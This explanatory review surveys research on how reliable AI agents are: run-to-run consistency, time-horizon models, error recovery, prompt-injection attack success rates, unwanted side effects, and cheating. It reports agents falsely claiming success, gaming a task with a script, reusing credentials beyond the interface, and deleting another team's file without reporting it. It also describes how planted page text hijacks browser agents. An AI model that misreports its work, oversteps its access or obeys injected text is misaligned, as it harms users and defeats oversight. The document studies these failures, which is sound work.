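A real user knows whether they meant one document or all of them, and an agent could ask. But the user often doesn't know that an attempt has failed, and the agent's report is unreliable. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, compared agents' closing messages with the graded results on 97 professional tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrongly reported success on 17 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55, although about half of Sonnet's false reports were milder overstatements. An agent that retries only when it notices a failure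 would not retry any of these tasks.

Some of the improvement also came from working around faults in the benchmark. One task requires five addresses, but its check accepts exactly three. When the clarified instruction specified three, the agent went from succeeding in none of three runs to succeeding in all three. Another task is to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude did so, but the check tested a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as idle. The simulated user then supplied the name and value of that setting. In cases like these, the original scores understate the agents' ability, and the gains overstate how much clearer requests would help in ordinary use.

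### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Repeating a success is only one part of being reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define four dimensions:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
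- **Robustness:** whether it copes with rephrased instructions, failing tools and changes such as renamed data fields.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is more confident when it is right.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA contains research questions that require browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer-service requests for an airline. They ran every task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded requests and simulated faults.

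Overall reliability improved only slightly over those 24 months, and more slowly than accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their success rates more closely, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently. Many coped well when a tool broke but did worse when someone reworded the request.

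The way the study scores consistency explains part of the slow progress. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, the score for that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Zero successes also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. This keeps consistency separate from skill, as the researchers intended. But when an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score drops even though it has become more useful, whereas its pass^k can't fall.

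The finding that consistency lags behind accuracy therefore holds by the study's own measures, but it doesn't mean that the share of tasks agents complete repeatedly has stayed the same since 2024. The two benchmarks also don't test desktop use, and the researchers ran each with a single harness.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a similar rule for banks and other financial firms, under which an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement would not be approved, however good its average performance. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that the standard should depend on whether someone checks the agent's work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its output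 but unacceptable when it works alone.

### Repeated runs of newer models

In tests on real screens, agents' results still vary a good deal from run to run. *GUI-HARVEST* ran several models three times each on OSWorld-Verified, with a limit of 15 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in at least one run and at least partly succeeded in another on 12.7% of the tasks. GPT-5 did so on 12.4%, and Qwen3-VL-32B, the least stable model, on 20.4%.

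An agent's average score can stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface elements, ran GPT-5 mini twice using only screenshots. It scored 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome, half going from pass to fail and half from fail to pass. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored about 95% with a browser harness, had a different outcome on 2.5% of tasks.

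The repeated-run results for models from the second half of 2026 come from tests in which the agent doesn't use a screen. The largest of these tests is Thinkingbox, a set of 507 simulated business tasks such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records through software tools. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran every task 20 times with each model.

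The next table compares some of their results with the earlier ones from OSWorld. The last column divides pass^k by the single-run score, which gives the chance that, after one success, all the other runs of that task succeed.

| Model | Test | Runs | Single-run success | All runs succeed | Chance of repeating a success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld | 3 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
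| GPT-5 | OSWorld | 3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OSWorld | 3 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Thinkingbox | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Thinkingbox | 20 | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | Thinkingbox | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Thinkingbox | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 score almost the same on a single run, but over 20 runs Astra completed nearly half of the tasks every time and Kimi K3 fewer than a fifth. Astra also nearly matched Claude Opus 5 over 20 runs, despite scoring eight points lower on a single run. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so it can evidently do most of this work, but it isn't reliable enough to handle customers' accounts unsupervised.

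The newest models were also inconsistent on command-line work. Sediqin and colleagues used five runs of each of the 66 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run, but failed 21 of those at least once in the other four. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent, passing 47 on its first run and failing 13 of those at least once in the others. On *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 13 recent models solved 23% to 37% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, and 10% to 29% all three times.

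Stability appears to improve between some versions but not others. On Terminal-Bench, 11 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 19 first-run passes were unstable, compared with 11 of 37 for GPT-6.1 Sol. On Agents' Last Exam, however, Claude Opus 5.5 was less stable than Claude Opus 5. Measurements of stability are also noisy, so small differences between models mean little. In two separate sets of five runs on Agents' Last Exam, 25% and 46% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied, even though the tasks in the second set all came from the first.

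Agents score much higher on short desktop tasks than on these tests, and a high score limits how unreliable an agent can be. If each task has a fixed chance of success from run to run, pass^k must lie between the single-run score raised to the power k and the single-run score itself. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which puts its chance of three successes in a row between 64% and 86%. Over ten runs the range is 22% to 86%, so even a high single-run score doesn't show whether an agent can handle a weekly job ten weeks in a row.

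### Running several attempts and choosing the best

If an agent can do a task but sometimes fails, one remedy is to run several copies and keep the best result. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Behavior Judge that does this. Each copy works on its own virtual machine from the same starting point. A model then compares the screenshots before and after every action and describes what changed, zooming in on where the agent clicked. This can reveal, for example, that a click on "Save" had no effect. A judge model then compares the descriptions of all the runs and picks one run.

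On OSWorld, choosing from ten runs raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.6% to 69.9% and GPT-5 mini's from 49.8% to 60.2%. Unlike the retries described earlier, this method doesn't need the benchmark's evaluator. But the judge still makes mistakes. A perfect judge would pick a successful run whenever there was one. For GPT-5, at least one run succeeded on about 78% of the tasks, so Behavior Judge achieved roughly half of the possible gain.

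The quality of the judge matters more than the number of attempts. A different judge, which scored each of GPT-5 mini's runs separately instead of comparing them, raised the success rate by less than a point, to 50.4%. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) found an even larger difference between judges in a small simulation using stored runs of 14 tasks. The best judge raised the success rate from 22.9% to 45.5% with ten runs to choose from, while the runs GPT-5.2 chose succeeded slightly less often than a single run would have. Some judges did best with five runs and worse with ten, probably because the extra runs included more failures that looked like successes.

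Cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The agent in the OSWorld experiment needed about 35 model calls and 15 minutes per run, so ten runs take about 350 calls before any judging. Running the copies in parallel saves time but not money. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72 per attempt on the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, so ten attempts would cost $720.

The method also assumes that the rejected attempts have no lasting effects. This is true of a spreadsheet edited on ten virtual machines, since the user can keep one copy and delete nine, but not of a refund, an email or an order from a live shop. If ten copies of an agent each submit a travel claim, choosing the best one doesn't withdraw the rest. Li and colleagues had to give every attempt on Thinkingbox its own copy of the company's records so that one run's changes wouldn't affect the next, but ordinary users can't copy their bank's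 records this way.

A related problem with retrying is that the failed attempt may already have changed something. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of agents on old business software, therefore scores the state of the system after the agent's attempt separately from whether the agent finished the job. A run that fails without damaging anything can be better than one in which the agent reports success but leaves a wrong record.

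A partial solution is to run several attempts, stopping each just before the first irreversible step, such as submitting a form, and then complete only the chosen one. This works only where the software separates preparing an action from carrying it out. On a site that saves each change immediately, every attempt takes effect before one can be chosen.

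## Why do agents fail on long tasks, and is that changing?

Agents usually fail on long tasks because they make a wrong decision, don't notice it and keep building on it. They rarely fail because they can't click the right button. The length of software tasks that AI models can finish is growing quickly. The tasks they can finish by operating a screen appear to be much shorter, and agents still correct few of their own mistakes.

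### The compounding-error argument

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, mistakes on different steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing an n-step task is then pⁿ.

Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0. An agent that gets 99.5% of its steps right would complete 318 steps without a mistake about 20% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to get about 99.97% of its steps right, or roughly one mistake in 3,000 steps.

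At 99.5% per step, an agent would complete 86% of 30-step tasks, and tasks on the original OSWorld average about 30 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, close to both predictions. The match is partly luck, because none of the three assumptions holds.

Some steps matter more than others. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it, but one that misreads an amount may copy it into every later form. If a task depends on 20 decisions and the agent gets each right 92% of the time, it succeeds about 19% of the time. An agent that must get 318 steps right, at 99.5% accuracy per step, succeeds nearly as often. The overall score therefore doesn't show whether an agent needs more reliable clicking or better judgement.

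Agents seem to fail on long tasks mainly because of poor judgement. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced each of 619 failed attempts by six agents to the first mistake the agent never undid. Of these mistakes, 57.3% were errors of planning and perception, such as choosing records from the wrong year. Another 23.5% were errors about when to stop, and 19.1% were badly executed actions.

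Mistakes also cluster, since agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Suppose an agent errs on 0.1% of steps in half of its tasks and on 0.9% in the other half. Its average error rate is still 0.5%, but over 318 steps it completes 73% of the easier tasks and 6% of the harder ones. Its overall completion rate is 39%, almost twice what the simple formula predicts.

Finally, agents could become much better at long tasks by fixing more of their mistakes, even if they made just as many. An agent that errs on 0.5% of steps but catches and fixes half of its errors would complete a 318-step task 45% of the time. If it fixed nine in ten, it would succeed 85% of the time.

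### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a time-based version of the compounding argument in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks of known length, mostly in software. Ord found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time could explain much of the drop in success on longer tasks. He suggested this happens because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of work.

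Under this model, each agent has a half-life T, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/T)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

T is the same thing as METR's 50% time horizon, but METR fits a different curve. In a March technical note, METR (2026) gives the chance of success as

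1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both numbers separately for each model. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.58.

The best public models now have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours. The next table shows the horizon each curve would imply for such a model at higher success rates. The last column uses Opus 4.6's slope, so it is only an illustration.

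| Required success rate | Longest task, half-life model | Longest task, METR's curve with Opus 4.6's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 37 minutes |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 35 seconds |

Under either curve, someone who needs dependable results can give an agent only tasks much shorter than its 50% time horizon. METR's curve predicts lower success rates than the half-life model for short tasks but higher ones for very long tasks. For a task of 108 hours, four times the horizon, the half-life model gives a 6% chance of success and METR's curve gives 31%.

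The 35-second figure is not a realistic limit. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. About 230 tasks, with typically eight attempts at each, are too few to estimate a 99% horizon precisely with any curve.

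The Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long parts last, allows the risk of failure per minute to rise or fall during a task. Ord's model is the special case in which the risk stays constant. Gus Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve to METR's data. METR compared several curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull did about as well as METR's usual curve, and a version of METR's curve with the same slope for every model did best.

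The risk of failure per minute can drop over time even if agents don't become more careful as they go. If some tasks are much harder than others, agents fail most of the hard ones early, so the attempts still running are mostly at easier tasks.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also provides evidence against a constant risk on short tasks. Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a fixed relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

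### How fast are time horizons growing?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

Growth appears to have sped up, although METR has also changed its tasks. In a January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, compared with 165 days on its earlier set of tasks. The November figure is about 110 days.

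The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. METR's margin of error for a recent model is often a factor of two in each direction, mainly because a few tasks have a large influence on the estimate. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7 when METR left out the publicly available tasks, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. METR also has to estimate how long each task takes a person, and people's times vary widely.

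*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

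METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do 27 hours of any office work. The November tests also included work that requires judgement, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the model-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

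### Long tasks on a screen

*OSWorld 2.0* has the most useful data on screen-based work. It sorts tasks by length, using two annotators' estimates of how long each would take a skilled person. The table shows strict completion for four models from the first half of 2026.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
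| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure per minute, fits these results badly. If tasks in the shortest group take 30 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 completes 24% of them, the model predicts that GPT-5.5 would complete about 0.5% of tasks that take nearly two hours. It completed 16.7%. METR's formula with Opus 4.6's slope comes much closer, predicting about 13%.

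The completion rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, up to about two and a quarter hours, then drops to almost zero. The drop may be real, but each group contains few tasks. A model with an 8% chance of completing each of the 17 longest tasks would still have about a one-in-four chance of completing none of them.

No model in the table reached 50% even on the shortest tasks, so their 50% horizons on this benchmark were below 45 minutes. On the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes, strong models of the same period completed around 80%. Their horizon for screen work was therefore probably between a few minutes and 45 minutes. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.7, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. The comparison is rough because OSWorld 2.0 tasks have many separate checks and differ from METR's in other ways besides using a screen.

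The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent using a computer. OSWorld 2.0 classed a task as easy for agents if five models averaged a partial score above 70%, and hard if they averaged below 30%. Of the tasks a person can do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent clicks where the pop-up was in the last screenshot. The paper concludes that trends from software tasks carry over only partly to computer use.

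### What goes wrong in OSWorld 2.0

The researchers studied the attempts in detail and found that agents could usually operate the programs and write code. The agents struggled most to keep an accurate picture of the whole task over hundreds of steps.

In one task, the agent must record approved purchases in a workbook while new messages arrive in the team chat. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed an approval. Agents often ignored such messages, and even when they read one, they often failed to correct their earlier work.

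Agents also lost track of requirements stated at the start, such as a file format or a naming rule. On the reimbursement task, one agent submitted the claim after 493 steps but earned only 76% of the credit, because it entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. It had found most of the information it needed but lost or changed some details before entering them in the form.

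An agent should ask the user when information is missing, but weaker models often carried on without it. In a visa task, some submitted an application with incomplete financial evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a certificate for $12,000 fell short of the required amount, asked for a new one and checked it before submitting.

Even more often, the agent stopped too early or declared success without sufficient checks. This happened in 83% of GPT-5.5's attempts and 80% of Opus 4.7's, according to labels that GPT-5.5 assigned and people checked. Step or time limits contributed in 24% of Opus 4.7's attempts but only 1% of GPT-5.5's, so extra time alone would not have helped GPT-5.5 much.

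The labels also suggest that some failures weren't entirely the agents' fault. In about 40% of each model's attempts, a mismatch between the visible state of the task and the state recorded for scoring may have contributed.

The next table breaks the results down by type of difficulty. Each cell gives strict completion, with the partial score in brackets. A task can appear in several rows.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
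|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several sources | 46 | 13.0% (52.9%) | 13.0% (52.4%) |
| Visual or spatial precision | 45 | 13.3% (43.9%) | 11.1% (51.2%) |
| Working out unstated information | 43 | 18.6% (50.4%) | 14.0% (47.3%) |
| Tracking many items | 43 | 11.6% (52.5%) | 14.0% (50.6%) |
| Resolving conflicting information | 39 | 15.4% (48.0%) | 20.5% (51.4%) |
| Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 13.3% (44.0%) | 6.7% (47.0%) |
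| Following a tutorial | 22 | 9.1% (43.2%) | 9.1% (37.5%) |
| Changes during the task | 10 | 30.0% (45.1%) | 30.0% (46.2%) |
| A constantly moving screen | 6 | 33.3% (36.1%) | 50.0% (57.8%) |
| Needing to ask the user | 6 | 16.7% (52.0%) | 16.7% (43.1%) |

These scores don't show what caused each failure. An agent may fail before it reaches the difficult part of a task, or pass by avoiding that part. GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game by inserting a script that read the picture and pressed the keys, so its success doesn't show how well it handles a moving screen.

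The researchers therefore also checked whether each agent had reached the difficulty and failed because of it. They concluded that agents are weakest when they have to recover or keep track of information that isn't in front of them: unstated facts, long lists of items, conflicting records and changes during the task. The raw scores don't show this pattern. Opus 4.7 had its lowest strict score on tutorials, GPT-5.5 had its lowest on media editing, and both did better on the ten tasks that changed midway than they did on average.

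Every model used less than 7% of its step budget to detect and repair errors. The agents failed most of their tasks, often after seeing evidence that something was wrong, so the low share doesn't mean they had few mistakes to fix.

### Can agents notice and repair their mistakes?

Mistakes are hard to repair partly because they surface late. In the failures Hu and colleagues studied, the first visible sign of trouble came a median of 17 steps after the mistake. In 60% of the cases where a sign appeared, it came only at the last step. For example, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant chain. Kimi K3 failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on and wrongly reported success at step 43.

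To test recovery, Hu and colleagues replayed failed attempts up to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake. They then returned control to the same agent without telling it that anything was wrong. The agent had the task, its history and up to 100 more steps, but could see only the 20 most recent screenshots.

Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the mistake most often, in up to 44% of cases, depending on how far the replay had gone. No other agent reached 33%. But Opus 4.8 completed at most 7.7% of the tasks within three tries, while GPT-5.5, which completed the most, reached at most 25.5%.

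Noticing a mistake helped only a little. Averaged across the six agents, runs in which the agent recognised the problem succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the others. Agents often identified an error but left the affected files or records unchanged, or fixed only some of the consequences.

When the wait after the mistake increased from 20 to 25 steps, GPT-5.5 became more likely to notice it (from 16.2% to 21.0%) but less likely to complete the task (from 25.5% to 18.9%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the damage becomes more visible as it spreads, while the screenshot that shows its cause drops out of the agent's view.

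These figures probably understate how often agents recover in ordinary use. The test includes only tasks the agent had already failed, so it leaves out every attempt where the agent made a mistake but fixed it in time.

Another possible remedy is for the agent to return to an earlier state. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this after being put into a faulty state. Comparing screenshots can miss a change to a hidden setting, so the researchers replayed the remaining actions of a successful attempt from the restored state and checked whether they still produced the right result.

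Agents rarely tried to return to an earlier state without being told to. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions to return to a given state raised success by about 18 percentage points on average, with the largest gains for general-purpose models. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on attempts that only move forward weakens a model's ability to go back. However, an agent doesn't always need to restore an earlier state; for example, it can often correct a wrong amount directly.

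Recovery instructions had little effect on success over whole tasks. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Both changes are close to the variation between runs, but a failed recovery can do harm. In one example, a terminal window covered the font menu after the agent tried to go back, and the agent carried on as if the menu were still open.

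### What has improved?

Agents now finish more long tasks than they did in June 2026. Hu and colleagues cite Snorkel AI's public leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0, where the best strict score in September was 44.3%, more than double the best result in the benchmark's paper. The best partial score on the same leaderboard was 77.7%, so agents still often did most of a task and failed a few checks.

When a long session fills a model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, the harness usually replaces the history with a summary. Each summary can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. In its September launch announcement, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex, its coding agent, to address this problem. The feature lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next. Astra can also search the earlier windows for details it didn't write down.

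Astra can ask questions in Codex while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions on minor points but waits before making consequential decisions. OpenAI also says that Astra follows new instructions without losing track of the original request, as earlier models sometimes did.

OpenAI doesn't report how much any of these changes helps on its own. Astra's partial score on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0 was about seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the two models differ in many other ways. On a more specific test, finding one of several similar items in a conversation of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%.

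Better retrieval should reduce forgetting, but an agent also has to realise there is something to look up. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit error messages but overlooked details and skipped final steps when nothing prompted them. Visible progress counters helped them stay on track, so a harness that displays a checklist of what remains might also help.

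Training on repaired mistakes has produced the clearest measured gain. Hu and colleagues collected about 8,600 attempts in which an agent had made a real error and a model had then completed the task, at first with hints. They removed the hints and trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to reproduce the repairs. When the trained model took over attempts that already contained an error, it detected the error 35.2% of the time, up from 19.9%. When it started from scratch on MyPCBench, a set of personal computer tasks, it completed 24.5% of them within three tries, up from 9.2%. Training on a similar amount of successful work from the same tasks raised that figure only to 13.8%, so most of the gain came from the repairs.

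The trained model also improved on live websites it hadn't been trained on, from 24.1% to 34.9%. But when it took over the original model's failed attempts 20 or more steps after the mistake, it completed none of them.

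## What happens when a page is hostile or a mistake cannot be undone?

A success rate measures how often an agent fails, but not how much harm its failures do. Suppose two agents each complete 95 of 100 online orders correctly. In the other five cases, one agent stops before paying, and its user loses a few minutes, while the other buys the wrong goods or ships them to a stranger. Only the first agent could safely work alone, even though both have the same success rate.

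Real agents with similar task scores can also differ in how often they cause harm. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had partial scores within three points of each other on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. But in OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, Opus 5 caused bad outcomes nearly five times as often as Astra.

An agent can do harm by obeying text that an attacker planted, by causing side effects its user didn't want, or by reporting a success that didn't happen. The last two happen even on pages that no attacker has touched.

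### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a page, file or message and meant to make an agent follow someone other than its user. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines the indirect form as instructions in content that the agent retrieves while working, such as a document or a support ticket. A user who asks an agent to compare prices at five shops may never see the page that contains the attack.

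The weakness exists because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents through the same channel, and nothing in that channel forces the model to treat the request as a command and the page as only information. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, which makes a model less likely to follow instructions on the page but doesn't rule it out.

Browser agents are especially exposed to attacks. Anthropic points out that every page, embedded document and advertisement could carry one, and that an agent under an attacker's influence can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Attacks can also affect assistants outside the browser. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, let attackers extract data without the user doing anything.

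### How often do attacks succeed?

Attack success rates have fallen sharply during 2026, at least for the attacks that companies test. The table shows results for Anthropic's models, from VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security startup that tests AI models.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
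| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
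| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

In results from February 2026, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a narrow coding environment, but attacks often succeeded when it operated a screen. There, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts, so the model must have resisted some attacks very consistently. But an attacker can plant text on many pages and wait for many agents to visit, so the rate over repeated attempts is a better guide to the risk than the rate for one.

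In Anthropic's agent-safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol are slightly weaker. According to Cross, the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

A score of zero doesn't prove that an agent is immune. Zero successes in 129 scenarios would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if future attacks resembled the ones in the test. Attackers also look for methods that the test left out. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried an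 attack designed for that agent and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. His page never told the model to do anything harmful, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would not have found any.

Independent tests also suggest that the problem persists. In one of Gray Swan's public contests, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and attacks succeeded against every model (Gray Swan's *Latest News*, March 2026). In another test, 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models (Zou 2025, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*). The models in both tests are now old, but PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026, includes successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor works in AI security and benefits from alarming results. However, OpenAI, which has an interest in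 the opposite conclusion, conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved (The Decoder).

### Side effects the user didn't want

*OSWorld 2.0* adds safety checks to some of its tasks and keeps their results separate from the task score. The checks look for leaked passwords, damaged documents, a full disk, new administrator rights and programs left running. In one task, an agent uploaded a software project with a secret access key still in one of its files. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space but still downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk.

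*OSWorld 2.0* also checked all 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for unsafe behaviour. Agents read hidden application data in about 14% of attempts and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings. The two models had almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface on 45 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 27. Most of the difference came from changes to system settings, which Opus 4.7 made on 35 tasks and GPT-5.5 on six.

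These counts overstate the damage, because force-quitting a frozen program or reading a page's hidden data can be harmless. The 12 attempts in which an agent reused login credentials to act outside the interface are more worrying. The researchers found that agents tended to do such things when they were stuck, which is when a careful assistant would have asked for help.

OpenAI measured bad outcomes more directly in its internal benchmark, using computer-use tasks chosen because they were likely to provoke misbehaviour. It ran every model on the same generic harness, then repeated the test on its own models with Auto-review, a safeguard that automatically checks the agent's actions.

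| Model | Bad outcomes | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Ordinary tasks should produce far fewer bad outcomes than these test tasks. The gap between the models is more informative, but OpenAI chose the tasks and ran the comparison. If it chose tasks on which its earlier models had misbehaved, the test would exaggerate Astra's improvement over Sol.

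User reports give a rough idea of how serious such failures are in practice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, mostly from sites that software developers use. A language model classified 622 of them as destructive actions. It rated about 79% of all the complaints as negligible or minor and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions passed without incident, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm.

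### Cheating and false reports

An agent that can't finish a task properly may cheat, then report that it succeeded. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and never filed a report.

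| Model | Runs with cheating |
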